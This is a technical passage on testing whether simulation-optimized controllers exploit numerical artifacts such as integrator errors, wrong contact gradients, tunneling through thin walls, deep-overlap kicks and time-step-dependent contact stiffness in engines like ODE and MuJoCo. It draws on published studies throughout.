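Dontchev and colleagues repair the scheme by replacing uₖ with uₖ₊½ in the first equation, so that the whole step uses one control value. A large command now increases the objective being minimized. At h = 0.1, the lowest reported objective value is about 0.866, close to the true minimum of 0.864, and the error in the optimized control shrinks in proportion to h².

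*Runge-Kutta methods in optimal control and the transformed adjoint system* (Hager, 2000) gives a more general condition. A Runge-Kutta method combines the rates of change from within a step using fixed weights, and in the failing scheme the first weight is zero. Hager shows that the optimized solutions can diverge from the true solution unless all the weights are positive. If they are, first- and second-order methods keep their order when an optimizer chooses the control. A third-order method must satisfy one extra condition to keep its order, and a fourth-order method must satisfy four. The common four-stage explicit methods of fourth order satisfy all four.

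These results also require smooth equations of motion and an objective that rises steeply enough as the control moves away from the optimum. They guarantee that, for small enough h, the discretized problem has a local optimum near the true one, but not that a search will converge to it. The theorems generally do not cover robots whose feet strike the ground, because hard impacts are not smooth.

Even in a smooth problem, the step may have to be very small before the optimized control becomes accurate. Dontchev and colleagues tested the repaired scheme on an oscillator whose best control rises and falls eight times, within fixed limits. The method converges, but three successive halvings of the step, from 10 steps to 80, left the largest error in the control at 0.0199, the full width of the permitted range. The error fell to 0.0167 with 160 steps and to 0.0041 with 320.

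Schwartz (1996), in *Theory and Implementation of Numerical Methods Based on Runge-Kutta Integration*, uses the term "consistent approximations" for discretized problems whose solutions converge to a solution of the original problem. If a researcher can show that a simulator and its optimizer have this property, optimizing again at smaller steps is a sound way to find out how well the best behavior performs. This is useful after a refinement test has rejected a gait, since another gait might still work.

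Optimizing again to check an existing gait takes a lot of computation, because it repeats the whole search at each step size. In reinforcement learning, two training runs at the same step size can produce different controllers, so a change in score may come from the training rather than the step size. Neural networks trained together with a numerical solver can also adapt to that solver's errors.

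### A right answer from a scheme that fails as an integrator

The mismatch between simulating and optimizing can also help the optimizer. In *Convergence of Nonconvergent IRK Discretizations of Optimal Control Problems*, Betts, Biehn and colleagues report that SOCS, a trajectory optimizer developed by Boeing, sometimes reached the correct solution using a discretization that converges to a wrong one when used as an ordinary integrator.

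In the test problem used by Betts and colleagues, the control u sets the acceleration of a point at position x, and x has to stay on or above a given curve. From t = 2.27 to t = 4 the best path runs along the curve, so u has to equal the curve's second derivative there. Betts and colleagues computed this stretch in two ways, both based on the trapezoid rule, which averages the rates of change at the two ends of a step. First, they integrated directly, forcing x to lie exactly on the curve at every grid point. Second, they used the optimizer, which had to satisfy the same trapezoid equations but only had to keep x on or above the curve.

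With ten grid points, the difference between the two controls grew to about 24 at t = 4, where the correct control is 0. The optimizer's control was much closer to the correct one. The optimizer had placed the second grid point 0.007 above the curve, which had a large effect on every later control value. Adding the same offset to the direct integration brought its control very close to the optimizer's.

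They found that the departure shrank roughly in proportion to h³. They explain that it can still matter at small steps because errors in position can be amplified by up to about 1/h³ in their effect on the control, so the resulting change in the control may not shrink with h. They explained how the optimizer reached the right answer, but left open when it can be relied on to do so.

In this case, a checker who reran the trapezoid calculation along the curve and got a different control could wrongly reject a good solution. A refinement test should instead feed the optimized control into the equations of motion, which here only set the acceleration equal to the control. A standard integrator can solve these easily, and the checker can then measure how far the resulting path falls below the curve.

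### How trajectory designers check their solutions

Many trajectory optimizers use direct collocation, in which the optimizer chooses the states as well as the controls. As Schwartz explains, the equations of motion become conditions that these values must satisfy at a finite number of points in time. The optimizer hasn't simulated the motion from start to finish in the usual sense, so the states it returns are not evidence that its controls would produce them.

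In *Solving optimal control problems with non-smooth solutions using an integrated residual method*, Nita, Kerrigan and colleagues (2023) point out that a solution found by collocation may not be feasible in continuous time, because collocation does not guarantee accuracy between its chosen points. The usual response is to refine the mesh, the set of intervals into which the optimizer divides time. *Mesh Refinement Method for Solving Optimal Control Problems with Nonsmooth Solutions* (Miller, Hager and Rao, 2020) describes the standard loop, which alternates between solving the problem and refining the mesh until the solution meets an accuracy tolerance.

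This loop does optimize again at each level, and its accuracy tolerance makes it safer than comparing scores. In the Dontchev example, the cost would stop changing immediately, but re-simulating the first 0.1 seconds with two half steps would give a state of 0.00016 where the optimizer had 1. Re-optimizing on a finer mesh would not remove that error.

Nita and colleagues measure the error over the whole trajectory by substituting the solution into the equations of motion, squaring the mismatch and integrating it over time. Their optimizer minimizes the objective while keeping this integral below a set tolerance. Because the program approximates the integral with a finite number of sample points, they recompute it with a more accurate rule and solve the problem again if the two values differ too much. Without this second calculation, errors between the sample points could in principle go undetected,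 as the false optimum's spikes did between the midpoints.

A test of the method used a version of the Fuller problem, in which a bounded force has to bring a moving object to rest at its starting position. The ideal force switches direction infinitely many times, at ever shorter intervals. Loosening the error tolerance lowered the reported value of the quantity being minimized, so a designer who saw only that value would prefer the less accurate solutions.

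Independent re-integration is the most direct check. The designer keeps the starting state and the optimized control, discards the optimizer's other states, and runs an error-controlled integrator from start to finish. If the new path misses the target or breaks a constraint by more than the mission allows, the solution fails, however good its reported objective value. This is the replay form of the refinement test, with a different integrator instead of a smaller step.

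Interpolation also matters, because a smooth curve through control values that jump sharply would test a different control. OpenMDAO's *The Mountain Car Problem*, an example for the trajectory optimizer Dymos, has a solution with such jumps and warns that a single polynomial represents this kind of control poorly. It is better to keep the optimizer's own representation and end an integration step at each jump.

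### Gradients that stay wrong as the step shrinks

Some optimizers use the gradient of the simulated outcome, which is how fast the outcome changes with each adjustable number. A differentiable simulator computes gradients by applying the rules of calculus to its own program. The gradients may not converge as h shrinks, even when the simulated outcomes do.

*DiffTaichi* (Hu, Anderson and colleagues, 2019) demonstrated this with a ball that bounces off a frictionless floor without losing speed, in a simulation with no gravity. Starting the ball slightly higher delays the bounce, which leaves less time for the ball to rise afterwards. The ball ends lower by the same amount, so the derivative of final height with respect to starting height is −1. The paper's simple simulator gave +1, however small the time step was.

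The simulator detects collisions only at the ends of steps. A tiny increase in starting height usually leaves the bounce in the same step, so the ball spends the same number of steps falling and rising, and it ends higher by the same amount. If the ball moves at speed s and each step lasts h, raising the start by sh pushes the bounce into the next step, and the final height drops suddenly by 2sh. The graph of final height against starting height is therefore a sawtooth, with a slope of +1 between drops and an overall slope of −1. Shrinking h makes the teeth smaller, so the final heights converge, but the slope along each tooth stays at +1.

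Zhong, Han and Brikis (2022) compared several simulators on the same kind of bounce in *Differentiable Physics Simulations with Contacts*, using 480 steps per second. The methods that changed the velocity instantly, without working out when the collision occurred within the step, again gave a position derivative of +1. Their derivative with respect to starting velocity was about −0.1 instead of the correct −1. Some simulators with other contact models were wrong in different ways. Two that treated contact as a stiff spring gave position derivatives of −1.57 and +1, although the researchers suggest that details such as spring stiffness may explain this disagreement.

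The survey *Same Physics, Different Gradients* (Shu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) explains why such a result need not be a programming error. The derivative of the calculation the computer carried out can differ from the derivative of the continuous motion it approximates. The value of +1 is correct for the calculation, since it is the true slope of a tooth, but an optimizer that takes steps longer than a tooth needs the derivative of the continuous motion.

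Hu and colleagues fixed the problem by computing the time of impact within the step and reversing the velocity at that moment. This barely changed the simulated motion. A robot controller they optimized with the correction also worked in a simulator without it, which fits the view that the fault lay in the gradients. *Fast and Feature-Complete Differentiable Physics for Articulated Rigid Bodies with Contact* (2021) keeps the ordinary collision steps, because full continuous detection takes a lot of computation, and adjusts the gradients at elastic bounces to approximate those of continuous motion. The same problem arises in optimal control of systems that switch abruptly between equations. *Finite Elements with Switch Detection for Direct Optimal Control of Nonsmooth Systems* (2022) reports that gradients from standard Runge-Kutta discretizations of these systems do not converge to the true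 values as h shrinks, while those from its switch-detecting method do.

Smaller steps do improve the gradients for some contact models. *Differentiable Simulation of Hard Contacts with Soft Gradients for Learning and Control* (Paulus, Geist et al., 2025) compares an instant elastic bounce with a simplified version of MuJoCo's contact model, which uses a stiff force to spread the collision over time. The gradient for the instant bounce had the wrong sign at every step size. The gradient for the stiff force improved as the step shrank, because the force acts over a period that small steps can resolve. Fixed steps small enough for hard contacts made the simulation impractically slow, so the researchers used error-controlled integration. In a test with a bouncing cube, this reduced the gradient error by several orders of magnitude for the same computation.

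Correcting for the time of impact can still leave an error if the correction is approximate, as in simulators that assume the gap between two bodies closes at a constant rate. *Exact Collision Gradients for Ellipsoids in Differentiable Simulation* (Dutta and Dey, 2026) proves that the resulting gradient error grows with the time step, the curvature of the bodies and the obliqueness of the collision. Unlike the error in the simple bounce, this one vanishes as the time step goes to zero, but it can be large at ordinary steps.

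The main test is a pinball flipper that has to hit a ball to a target, simulated with a time step of 0.01 seconds. With the approximate gradients, the optimizer still missed by 18 centimeters after 3,000 iterations. Including the flipper's rotation in the approximation reduced the miss to 2.8 centimeters. With exact gradients, the optimizer found the correct control in 76 iterations. Over 20 targets, it came within a millimeter of all 20 with exact gradients, 10 with the approximation that included rotation, and none with the simpler approximation.

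A gradient-based optimizer that searches again at h/2 may therefore stop at much the same poor solution, so agreement between the two searches would be weak evidence that no better one exists. Re-simulating a fixed behavior uses no gradients, so the saw-blade problem causes only small errors in the outcome, which shrink with h. The refinement test can then confirm that the simulator predicted a bad shot accurately, but it cannot detect that a wrong gradient kept the optimizer from finding a good one.

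## Which exploits does a smaller time step reliably expose?

A smaller time step reliably exposes an exploit whose error shrinks in proportion to a power of the step size, such as the energy that explicit Euler adds to a fast oscillation. Each refinement removes part of the false gain, so three or four runs show a trend. Other exploits disappear only below a certain step size, so the test exposes them only if at least one run is below that threshold. For example, a body may jump over a thin wall between two steps, and it can keep doing so through several refinements that all give the same wrong result.

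The survey *Physical AI* (2026) lists artifacts that reinforcement learning can exploit: bodies that overlap, false impulses from numerical jitter, and contacts that stick when they should slide. According to the survey, the time step, solver tolerance, collision geometry and contact softness determine which of these an optimizer can find.

### Energy errors

Once the steps were small, halving h roughly halved the oscillator's false energy gain. Energy errors in contact simulations can shrink just as smoothly. Kurtz and Castro simulated a 0.1-kilogram ball that fell from one meter and bounced 11 times in ten seconds. With no friction or damping, the ball should have kept all its energy. Its energy error shrank in proportion to h with a first-order method and to h² with a second-order one.

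The ball was fairly soft, with a contact stiffness of 1,000 newtons per meter, so each bounce lasted about 30 milliseconds. Steps of a few milliseconds are short enough to capture the rise and fall of the force during a bounce that long. If the ball were 100 times stiffer, each bounce would last about 3 milliseconds, and the smooth trend would appear only at much smaller steps.

The error in the ball's case was a loss of energy, which can also help a behavior succeed. A robot might land a jump without bouncing because the integrator absorbs the impact. Refining the time step should then make the robot bounce.

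### Forces held constant for too long

Many simulators compute a motor's force once and hold it until the next step, although the joint keeps moving in the meantime. Sun, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Effective Parameters, Real Behavior*, worked out the effect on a joint whose servo acts like a spring and damper. They treated the held force as a reaction to a slightly old state, with a delay δt proportional to h. For small delays, the joint behaves as if it had different properties:

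effective damping = K_D − δt · K_P

effective inertia = J − δt · K_D

Here K_P is the servo's stiffness, K_D is its damping and J is the joint's inertia. Suppose K_P is 100, K_D is 2 and J is 0.1, in standard units. A delay of 5 milliseconds lowers the damping to 1.5 and the inertia to 0.09, so the leg is springier and lighter than specified in the model. An optimizer could tune a gait to these false properties. Each halving of h halves both errors, so the gait's advantage should fade gradually.

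The same formula predicts that the damping reaches zero at a delay of about 20 milliseconds, and that with longer delays the joint gains energy as it swings. The formula is less accurate for delays this long, but it shows how a gradual error can lead to a sudden failure.

Sun and colleagues, who did not rerun any trained controllers, propose compensating for a coarse step by entering a higher damping and inertia than the real robot has. In the example, the simulator would need a damping of about 2.5 to behave like a robot with a damping of 2. If a researcher then reduced h but kept that setting, the simulated joint's effective damping would rise toward 2.5, about 25 percent more than the real joint's, and a sound gait might fail. Fitting parameters to real motion at a coarse step can introduce this kind of correction unintentionally, so the researcher should find out how the parameters were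 chosen before refining the step.

Strong forces on light parts cause larger errors. Kurtz and Castro simulated a vacuum gripper made of many small bellows, each a light cylinder on a spring. Each bellow pulled on nearby objects with up to 50 newtons, and the pull weakened to zero 4 centimeters away. With a fixed step of 10 milliseconds, a box passed deep into the gripper within half a second.

In a rough calculation, a force of 50 newtons accelerates a 10-gram part at 5,000 meters per second squared. Under semi-implicit Euler, a part that starts at rest moves 50 centimeters in one 10-millisecond step, far beyond the range of the suction. In a 1-millisecond step, it moves 5 millimeters. The distance moved in the first step is proportional to the square of the time step, so making the step 10 times smaller makes that distance 100 times smaller.

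Error-controlled integration at a tolerance of 10⁻³ removed the artifact in Kurtz and Castro's simulation. But the error-controlled version also accounted for how the suction force changes during a step, so the comparison does not show how much of the improvement came from smaller steps.

### Tunneling and the starting phase

A point moving at 25 meters per second can pass through a wall 1 centimeter thick if the simulator detects the wall only when the point is inside it at the end of a step. The point moves 25 centimeters in a 10-millisecond step and 2.5 centimeters in a 1-millisecond step, so it can still cross the wall undetected after a tenfold refinement. Detection is guaranteed only if each step covers no more than the wall's thickness, which requires a step of 0.4 milliseconds or less.

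Whether the point crosses the wall at a larger step depends on its starting phase, meaning where the ends of the steps fall relative to the wall. Suppose the wall extends from 101 to 102 centimeters ahead of where the point starts. The last column gives the share of possible phases at which the point gets through.

| Physics step h | Distance per step | Positions nearest the wall | Result | Phases that get through |
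|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 ms | 25 cm | 100 and 125 cm | Crosses | 96% |
| 5 ms | 12.5 cm | 100 and 112.5 cm | Crosses | 92% |
| 2.5 ms | 6.25 cm | 100 and 106.25 cm | Crosses | 84% |
| 1.25 ms | 3.125 cm | 100 and 103.125 cm | Crosses | 68% |
| 0.625 ms | 1.56 cm | 101.56 cm, inside | Detected | 36% |
| 0.3125 ms | 0.78 cm | 101.56 cm, inside | Detected | 0% |

The first four runs agree exactly, so a test at h, h/2, h/4 and h/8 would pass this false result. Repeated halving keeps all the old positions and adds new ones between them, so whenever the point crosses the wall in the finest of these runs, it also crosses in the other three. This happens at 68 percent of phases, so the false result doesn't depend on an unlucky choice of wall.

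The test is much stronger if the run is repeated with the starting position shifted by a random fraction of the distance covered in one step. With ten random shifts, the chance that the point gets through every time is about 2 percent at 1.25 milliseconds and 66 percent at the original 10 milliseconds, so the shifts are most useful at the finest step.

An optimizer can also find a behavior that works at only a small fraction of phases. If the point moved 1.1 centimeters per step, it would get through at about 9 percent of phases, and a search that adjusts the timing could find one of them. Random shifts would expose this exploit in about ten runs out of eleven, even at the original step size.

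Detecting the overlap may not be enough to stop the body. A constant contact force that stopped the point within the wall would have to act for 0.8 milliseconds, or only two steps of 0.4 milliseconds. Some simulators also push an overlapping body out through the nearest surface, which may be on the far side. A wider body can be detected with larger steps. A ball 4 centimeters wide overlaps the wall along 5 centimeters of its path, so the simulator will detect it at this speed with steps of up to 2 milliseconds.

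The researcher can estimate the threshold before rerunning the simulation by dividing the smallest relevant thickness by the highest relative speed in the recorded motion. If the shortest planned time step is longer than this, agreement between the runs is weak evidence that no tunneling occurred.

### The kick from a deep overlap

When a simulator finds two bodies overlapping, it pushes them apart, and if the overlap is deep, the push can throw them. In one anecdote collected by Lehman and colleagues, soft robots sank into the ground between large time steps, and the simulator pushed them upward.

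If the contact force acts like a spring, a smaller time step reduces the false energy a body can gain on impact. Suppose a 1-kilogram body hits a surface at 2 meters per second, and the contact stiffness is 10,000 newtons per meter. With a step of 10 milliseconds, the body can sink up to 2 centimeters before any force acts. The spring then releases up to 2 joules that the body never lost in compressing it, enough to double the body's kinetic energy. This maximum falls with the square of the time step, to 0.5 joules at 5 milliseconds and 0.02 joules at 1 millisecond. The gain in any one run depends on when contact occurs within a step, so here too the researcher should compare several starts.

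Other simulators try to remove the whole overlap in one step of length h, so an overlap of depth d requires a separation speed of d/h. If the body sank in during a single step at speed v, the depth is at most vh, so the separation speed can be as high as v at any step size. A smaller step makes the overlap shallower but does not necessarily reduce the separation speed. If the overlap has a cause unrelated to the step, its depth stays the same and the separation speed increases as h shrinks.

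In *When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy*, Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026) found overlaps of this last kind in a robot benchmark that uses the PhysX engine with a 4-millisecond step. In one episode, a robot placed a can in a basket, and the can's speed jumped from 0.2 to 22 meters per second in a single step, although the robot was not touching it. They traced such events to a fixed threshold in PhysX's collision code. The code reported overlaps between the can and pieces of the basket's thin wall that were typically 15 millimeters apart.

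Over 99 events, the median false overlap was 21.5 millimeters. Removing that overlap in one 4-millisecond step requires a speed of 5.4 meters per second, and the can's velocity typically changed by 4.4 meters per second. Zhou and colleagues did not vary the step, but removing the same overlap in one 1-millisecond step would require 21.5 meters per second. A smaller step would therefore probably make this artifact worse unless the engine capped the separation speed. When they changed only the faulty threshold, the number of scripted demonstrations with such an event on the can task fell from 18 to 1.

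Most of these kicks made the robot fail, but a few helped it. Across five tasks, 19 successful episodes of one trained policy contained a kick, and in some the can flew up and landed back in the basket. When the researchers replayed the recorded actions with a cap on the ejected object's separation speed, 10 of the 19 failed. There is no sign that the policy had learned to cause these kicks.

### Error left by a loosely solved step

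An iterative contact solver leaves some error in each step, and an optimizer may exploit it. For example, a foot might grip better than the friction law allows. If each iteration removes a fifth of the remaining error, 10 iterations leave about 11 percent of it and 32 leave less than 0.1 percent. The benefit of exploiting this error should therefore shrink quickly as the number of iterations rises, and the outcome should then stop changing.

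However, a tighter solver does not always give a more realistic result. Zhou and colleagues placed the can at 300 positions in and around its basket, nearly all of which made the two overlap, and let PhysX separate them. Raising the main iteration count from 10 to 32 increased the median exit speed from 8.8 to 16.8 meters per second, presumably because the looser solver had removed less of the overlap. Capping the separation speed at 0.1 meters per second stopped the engine from throwing the can, but this changed the engine's rule for separating bodies rather than solving it more accurately.

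### The dish-rack experiment

Kurtz and Castro compared step sizes on a task with many thin objects. A person remotely controlled a real two-armed robot to drop a spatula, a spoon, a mug and other items into a thin-walled plastic bin, then tip them onto a wire dish rack. The researchers replayed the recorded joint motions in simulation, using a stiff controller to keep the simulated arms on the recorded path. They ran the simulation with four fixed step sizes and with error control at four tolerances, and looked for objects that passed through one another or rattled.

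| Setting | Visible artifacts | Speed relative to real time |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed step, 20 ms | Yes | 102% |
| Fixed step, 10 ms | Yes | 180% |
| Fixed step, 2 ms | Yes | 43% |
| Fixed step, 1 ms | No | 21% |
| Error control, 10⁻¹ | Yes | 218% |
| Error control, 10⁻² | Yes | 463% |
| Error control, 10⁻³ | No | 342% |
| Error control, 10⁻⁴ | No | 132% |

Refining the time step tenfold, to 2 milliseconds, still left artifacts. They disappeared at 1 millisecond, but the simulation took nearly five times as long as the real motion. Error control at 10⁻³ gave an equally clean result about 16 times faster, because it took small steps only during difficult collisions.

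The comparison relied on one recorded motion and visual inspection, so smaller errors could remain at 1 millisecond. Error control can also miss a thin wall if both solutions it compares jump over it. Kurtz and Castro state that their method does not guarantee that thin objects stay apart. They recommend a tolerance slightly smaller than the smallest important feature in the scene, because the tolerance roughly corresponds to a length.

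A person steered the dish-rack motion and the suction-gripper demonstration was scripted, so no optimizer chose either motion for its score. The experiments show that ordinary handling of thin or light objects can require time steps of a millisecond or less, but they don't measure how often optimizers exploit larger time steps.

### Reruns of trained policies

The most direct evidence would come from rerunning simulation-trained controllers, unchanged, at smaller physics steps. No study published in 2025 or 2026 appears to report such a test. *PhySA* instead used a longer physics step and retrained the controller.

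*ODE Policy* (2026) refined the time step in the controller instead of the simulator. Its controller produces a path by integrating a learned rate of change, normally with one step for each of 20 decisions per second. Using two or four smaller steps moved the path by at most 1 millimeter, yet the success rate fell from 94.8 to 92.8 percent. A researcher who finds a similar drop after refining a simulator would therefore need many repeated runs before treating it as a sign of an exploit.

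Zhou and colleagues ran something closer to a refinement test, although they changed solver settings instead of the time step. In one set of runs, the policy reacted to the new simulation. With 32 solver iterations, it succeeded in 52 of 60 attempts (87 percent) at the can task, compared with 67 of 90 (74 percent) at the original setting. This difference could easily be due to chance.

They also replayed recorded actions with a higher iteration count. When they raised the count from the first step, 14 of the 21 failures that contained a kick became successes, but so did one of the two failures without a kick, so small early differences could alter the outcome even when there was no artifact to remove. They therefore kept the original settings until 0.1 seconds before the first kick, checked that the replay matched the recording exactly up to that point, and then raised the count. With this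 later change, 12 of the 21 failures became successes.

A refinement test could use the same design, keeping the original time step h until just before a suspicious event and then shrinking it. It would also need a control group. When the researchers applied their short cap on separation speed to 133 episodes without a kick, no outcomes changed, which makes it more likely that removing the kick caused the changes in the other episodes.

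Researchers could run the missing experiment with existing software. In LIBERO, another benchmark that Zhou and colleagues examined, the simulator takes 25 physics steps of 2 milliseconds for each action. One policy succeeded in 381 of 400 episodes, and a researcher could rerun it with 50 and 100 shorter steps per action. With 400 episodes at each setting, a drop of more than about 3 percentage points would be hard to explain by chance. But that policy was trained on examples, through supervised fine-tuning, so it had little opportunity to learn to exploit errors in the simulator. A controller trained by reinforcement learning inside the simulator would be a better subject.

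## Why do simulators of contact often have no limit to converge to?

A refinement test can only be conclusive if the results approach a limit as the step shrinks, and simulators of contact often have no such limit. The equations for rigid bodies in contact can have no solution, or several. Some simulators calculate the stiffness of a contact from the physics step h, so each finer run simulates a different material. Many simulators also perform a fixed number of solver iterations per step, so halving h also doubles the number of iterations per simulated second.

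The problem with the equations arises in rigid contact models, which allow no overlap between bodies. Compliant contact models let bodies overlap slightly and push them apart with a stiff spring force.

### Painlevé's sliding rod

In 1895 Paul Painlevé described a rigid rod that slides along a rough surface with its lower end in front. *Rigid-Body Dynamics with Friction and Impact* (Stewart, 2000) compares it to making chalk screech on a blackboard. The example uses Coulomb's law, under which the friction on a sliding contact is μN, where μ is the coefficient of friction and N is the force with which the surface pushes the rod away.

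Hogan and Kristiansen (2017), in *On the regularization of impact without collision*, write the upward acceleration of the rod's lower end as

a = b + pN

with a in multiples of gravity and N in multiples of the rod's weight. The number b is the acceleration without any contact force. It is −1 if the rod isn't rotating, and rotation makes it larger. The number p gives the effect of the contact force:

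p = 1 + α cos²θ − μα sin θ cos θ

Here θ is the angle between the rod and the surface, and α depends on how the rod's mass is distributed. For a uniform rod, α is 3.

With little friction, p is positive, so pushing the rod's lower end upward makes it accelerate upward. But friction grows with N, and it turns the rod in the direction that drives the lower end into the surface. With enough friction, this effect outweighs the upward push and p is negative.

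Suppose μ is 1.4 and θ is about 63 degrees, where tan θ = 2. Then p is 1.6 − 1.68 = −0.08. If the rod isn't rotating, the end stays on the surface only if −1 − 0.08N = 0, which gives N = −12.5. The surface would have to pull the rod down with a force of 12.5 times its weight, but a surface can only push. With N = 0 the end accelerates into the surface, and any positive N makes it accelerate faster, so the equations have no solution.

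If the rod rotates fast enough that b is +1, the contact conditions have two solutions. The rod's end can stay on the surface with N = 12.5, or it can lift off with N = 0.

For a uniform rod, the paradox requires μ above 4/3, which is more friction than most dry materials have. At μ = 1.4, it occurs only between about 56 and 70 degrees. The general threshold is 2√(1 + α)/α, which is lower for a rod with more of its mass near the middle and equals 0.75 when α = 8. Hogan and Kristiansen note that such paradoxes occur at realistic values in many engineering systems.

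### What the convergence proofs guarantee

The modern resolution is to allow impulsive forces, which change a body's velocity instantly, so the rod's velocity can jump even without a collision. Stewart used this idea in the first existence results that cover Painlevé's examples, announced in *Existence of solutions to rigid body dynamics and the Painlevé paradoxes*.

In *Convergence of a Time‐Stepping Scheme for Rigid‐Body Dynamics*, Stewart proved that the rigid-body problem has solutions by showing that the results of a simulation method converge to them as the time step shrinks. At each step, the method solves for contact forces that can only push, and only where bodies touch. *Convergence of a class of semi-implicit time-stepping schemes* later gave a framework for related methods that covers systems with contacts, joints and friction.

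These results show that a solution exists, but a refinement test also requires the solution to be unique. Existence proofs usually take runs at ever smaller time steps and show that some subsequence of them converges. Another subsequence might converge to a different solution, so an existence proof doesn't guarantee that repeatedly halving the step h gives the same solution as repeatedly dividing it by three.

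Hogan and Kristiansen instead put a stiff spring and damper between the rod and the surface. When the rigid model has no solution, the spring compresses, the growing friction stops the sliding end almost at once, and the end then lifts off. As the spring becomes stiffer, this sequence approaches an instant jump in velocity.

However, the speed at which the end lifts off depends on the contact's damping, even in the rigid limit. The rigid model has no damping parameter, so it cannot determine this speed.

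In the case with two rigid solutions, the end either lifts off directly or goes through the same violent jump, depending on whether its initial downward speed exceeds a threshold. That threshold is inversely proportional to the square root of the spring's stiffness, so a spring 100 times stiffer has a threshold ten times lower. In the rigid limit, an arbitrarily small error in speed can therefore determine which happens. A simulator makes such errors at every step, and they change with h.

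### Impacts that depend on their order

Multiple solutions more often come from a collision at two points at nearly the same time. *Set-Valued Rigid Body Dynamics for Simultaneous Frictional Impact* (Halm and Posa, 2021) gives the example of a phone that lands flat on two corners. If both corners hit together, the phone can come to rest. If the left corner hits first and sticks, the phone rotates until the right corner hits, then pivots about that corner while the left one lifts off. If the right corner hits first, the motion is mirrored.

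Suppose a phone 15 centimeters long falls at 2 meters per second with a tilt of 0.1 degrees. One corner is 0.26 millimeters lower than the other, so it lands 0.13 milliseconds earlier. A simulator that checks for contact every millisecond detects both impacts at the same check in about 87 percent of runs. If it resolves the two impacts together, the phone comes to rest. With a step of 0.1 milliseconds, the simulator always detects the lower corner first, and the phone pivots.

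This example has a limit, but three runs at 1, 0.5 and 0.25 milliseconds could easily agree on the wrong outcome. The limit is also fragile, because tilting the phone 0.1 degrees the other way reverses the outcome. If the phone is perfectly level, the simulator's own rule determines the result. According to MuJoCo's manual, one of the engine's solvers, which updates contact forces one after another, breaks the symmetry of systems that should be symmetric.

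Exactly simultaneous impacts are rare, but robots often have one contact already in place when another occurs. Halm and Posa describe a box that slides along the floor on one corner and hits a wall. If the simulator resolves both contacts together, the box stops, given enough friction. If it resolves the wall contact first, the floor then adds to the box's rotation and the box comes away from the wall. In a simple model of a walker taking an extremely wide step, with its legs 156 degrees apart, a single contact method allowed three outcomes for the back foot, which could lift, slide or stay where it was.

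The order of impacts is hard to predict in reality too. Stewart's 2000 review describes how Stoianovici and Hurmuzlu dropped steel bars onto a heavy block at various angles. Upright bars rebounded at 80 to 90 percent of their impact speed, flat bars at about 60 percent, and bars at some tilts at only 10 to 20 percent. The variation came mainly from vibration inside the bars, which a rigid model leaves out. Stewart estimates that if the timing of such vibrations matters, predicting the next impact of a robot moving at 1 meter per second would require knowing distances to within 0.1 millimeters.

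Halm and Posa therefore calculate a set of possible outcomes instead of choosing one. Their model applies the impulse of an impact in small increments. It may divide each increment among the contact points in any proportion, as long as friction obeys Coulomb's law at each point. The impact ends when no touching surfaces are still moving toward each other. The set consists of the different final velocities that result from different divisions.

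Proofs show that the model always has at least one solution, that every impact ends after a finite amount of impulse, and that bodies which start apart never overlap, but they don't cover bodies jammed between immovable surfaces. Given enough samples, a sampling algorithm can approximate the set of final velocities the model allows to any desired accuracy, with a probability as close to one as desired. The model doesn't predict which of these outcomes will occur, and some may never occur in reality.

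Halm and Posa warn that a robot that learns or plans in an ordinary simulator may rely on one of several possible outcomes without anyone noticing. An optimizer makes this more likely because it keeps a gait that scores well under the order of impacts the simulator happens to use. Repeating each run from slightly different starting positions, as in the tests for tunneling, can reveal such a gait without a set-valued simulator. If the robot stays up when its left foot lands first and falls when its right foot does, a smaller time step will not show which result is correct.

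### Contact stiffness that changes with the step

Some simulators would fail a refinement test even if their equations had unique solutions, because the time step is part of their contact model. The Open Dynamics Engine (ODE), a physics engine, describes the softness of a contact with two numbers. The error reduction parameter (ERP) is the fraction of an overlap that the engine tries to remove in the next step. Constraint force mixing (CFM) lets the contact give way in proportion to the force on it.

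ODE's *Manual* gives the settings that imitate a spring of stiffness k with damping c:

ERP = hk/(hk + c)

CFM = 1/(hk + c)

Solving these for the spring and damper gives

k = ERP/(h · CFM)

c = (1 − ERP)/CFM

Reducing h without changing ERP or CFM raises the stiffness but leaves the damping the same. The table shows this for the default ERP of 0.2 and a CFM of 10⁻⁴. The last two columns are for a 10-kilogram body resting on one contact.

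| Physics step h | Stiffness k (N/m) | Damping c (N·s/m) | Resting overlap | Damping ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 ms | 2 × 10⁵ | 8,000 | 0.49 mm | 2.8 |
| 1 ms | 2 × 10⁶ | 8,000 | 0.049 mm | 0.89 |
| 0.1 ms | 2 × 10⁷ | 8,000 | 0.005 mm | 0.28 |

A spring with a damping ratio above 1 returns to rest without oscillating, while one with a ratio well below 1 bounces. If a contact's damping ratio falls from the first range to the second as the time step shrinks from 10 milliseconds to 0.1, a contact that absorbed a robot's landing would now throw the robot back. A robot that falls over in the finer run may therefore be failing because the floor responds differently.

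The user can fix this by choosing k and c once and recalculating ERP and CFM at each step size. To keep the contact from the first row at h = 1 millisecond, the user would set ERP to 0.024 and CFM to 1.22 × 10⁻⁴. *Soft Constraints* (Catto, 2011) reports that ODE's formulas have a mathematical basis.

The dependence on h also makes error-controlled integration risky in this engine. The manual covers this under the heading "Variable Step Size: Don't!" An object on the ground settles at a small depth that depends on the step, so if the step keeps changing, the depth changes too, and the object jitters and may gain energy.

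MuJoCo's contacts depend on the time step, h, only when it is large. Users normally set a time constant, which is roughly how long a contact takes to correct an overlap, and the stiffness is proportional to one over its square. According to MuJoCo's manual, the engine raises any time constant shorter than 2h to 2h, unless the user turns this protection off. Without the protection, a contact could be too stiff for the integrator and make the simulation unstable.

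Suppose a user asks for a time constant of 4 milliseconds but simulates with a 5-millisecond step. MuJoCo uses 10 milliseconds, because it keeps the time constant at least twice as long as the step. Halving the step lowers the time constant to 5 milliseconds, and halving it again gives the requested 4. The contact is then 6.25 times stiffer than it was at first, and further refinement doesn't change its stiffness. The finer runs have a limit, but it is for a stiffer floor than the one on which the optimizer trained the robot. Setting the time constant to 10 milliseconds in every run would test the original behavior fairly. MuJoCo's default of 20 milliseconds avoids the problem for any step up to 10 milliseconds.

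Specifying a stiffness directly may not avoid MuJoCo's lower limit on the time constant. Newton is a newer physics engine that can use MuJoCo as its solver. *MuJoCo Integration*, a page in Newton's documentation, explains that Newton converts each contact's stiffness and damping into a time constant and damping ratio. The limit could then change the stiffness that the user entered.

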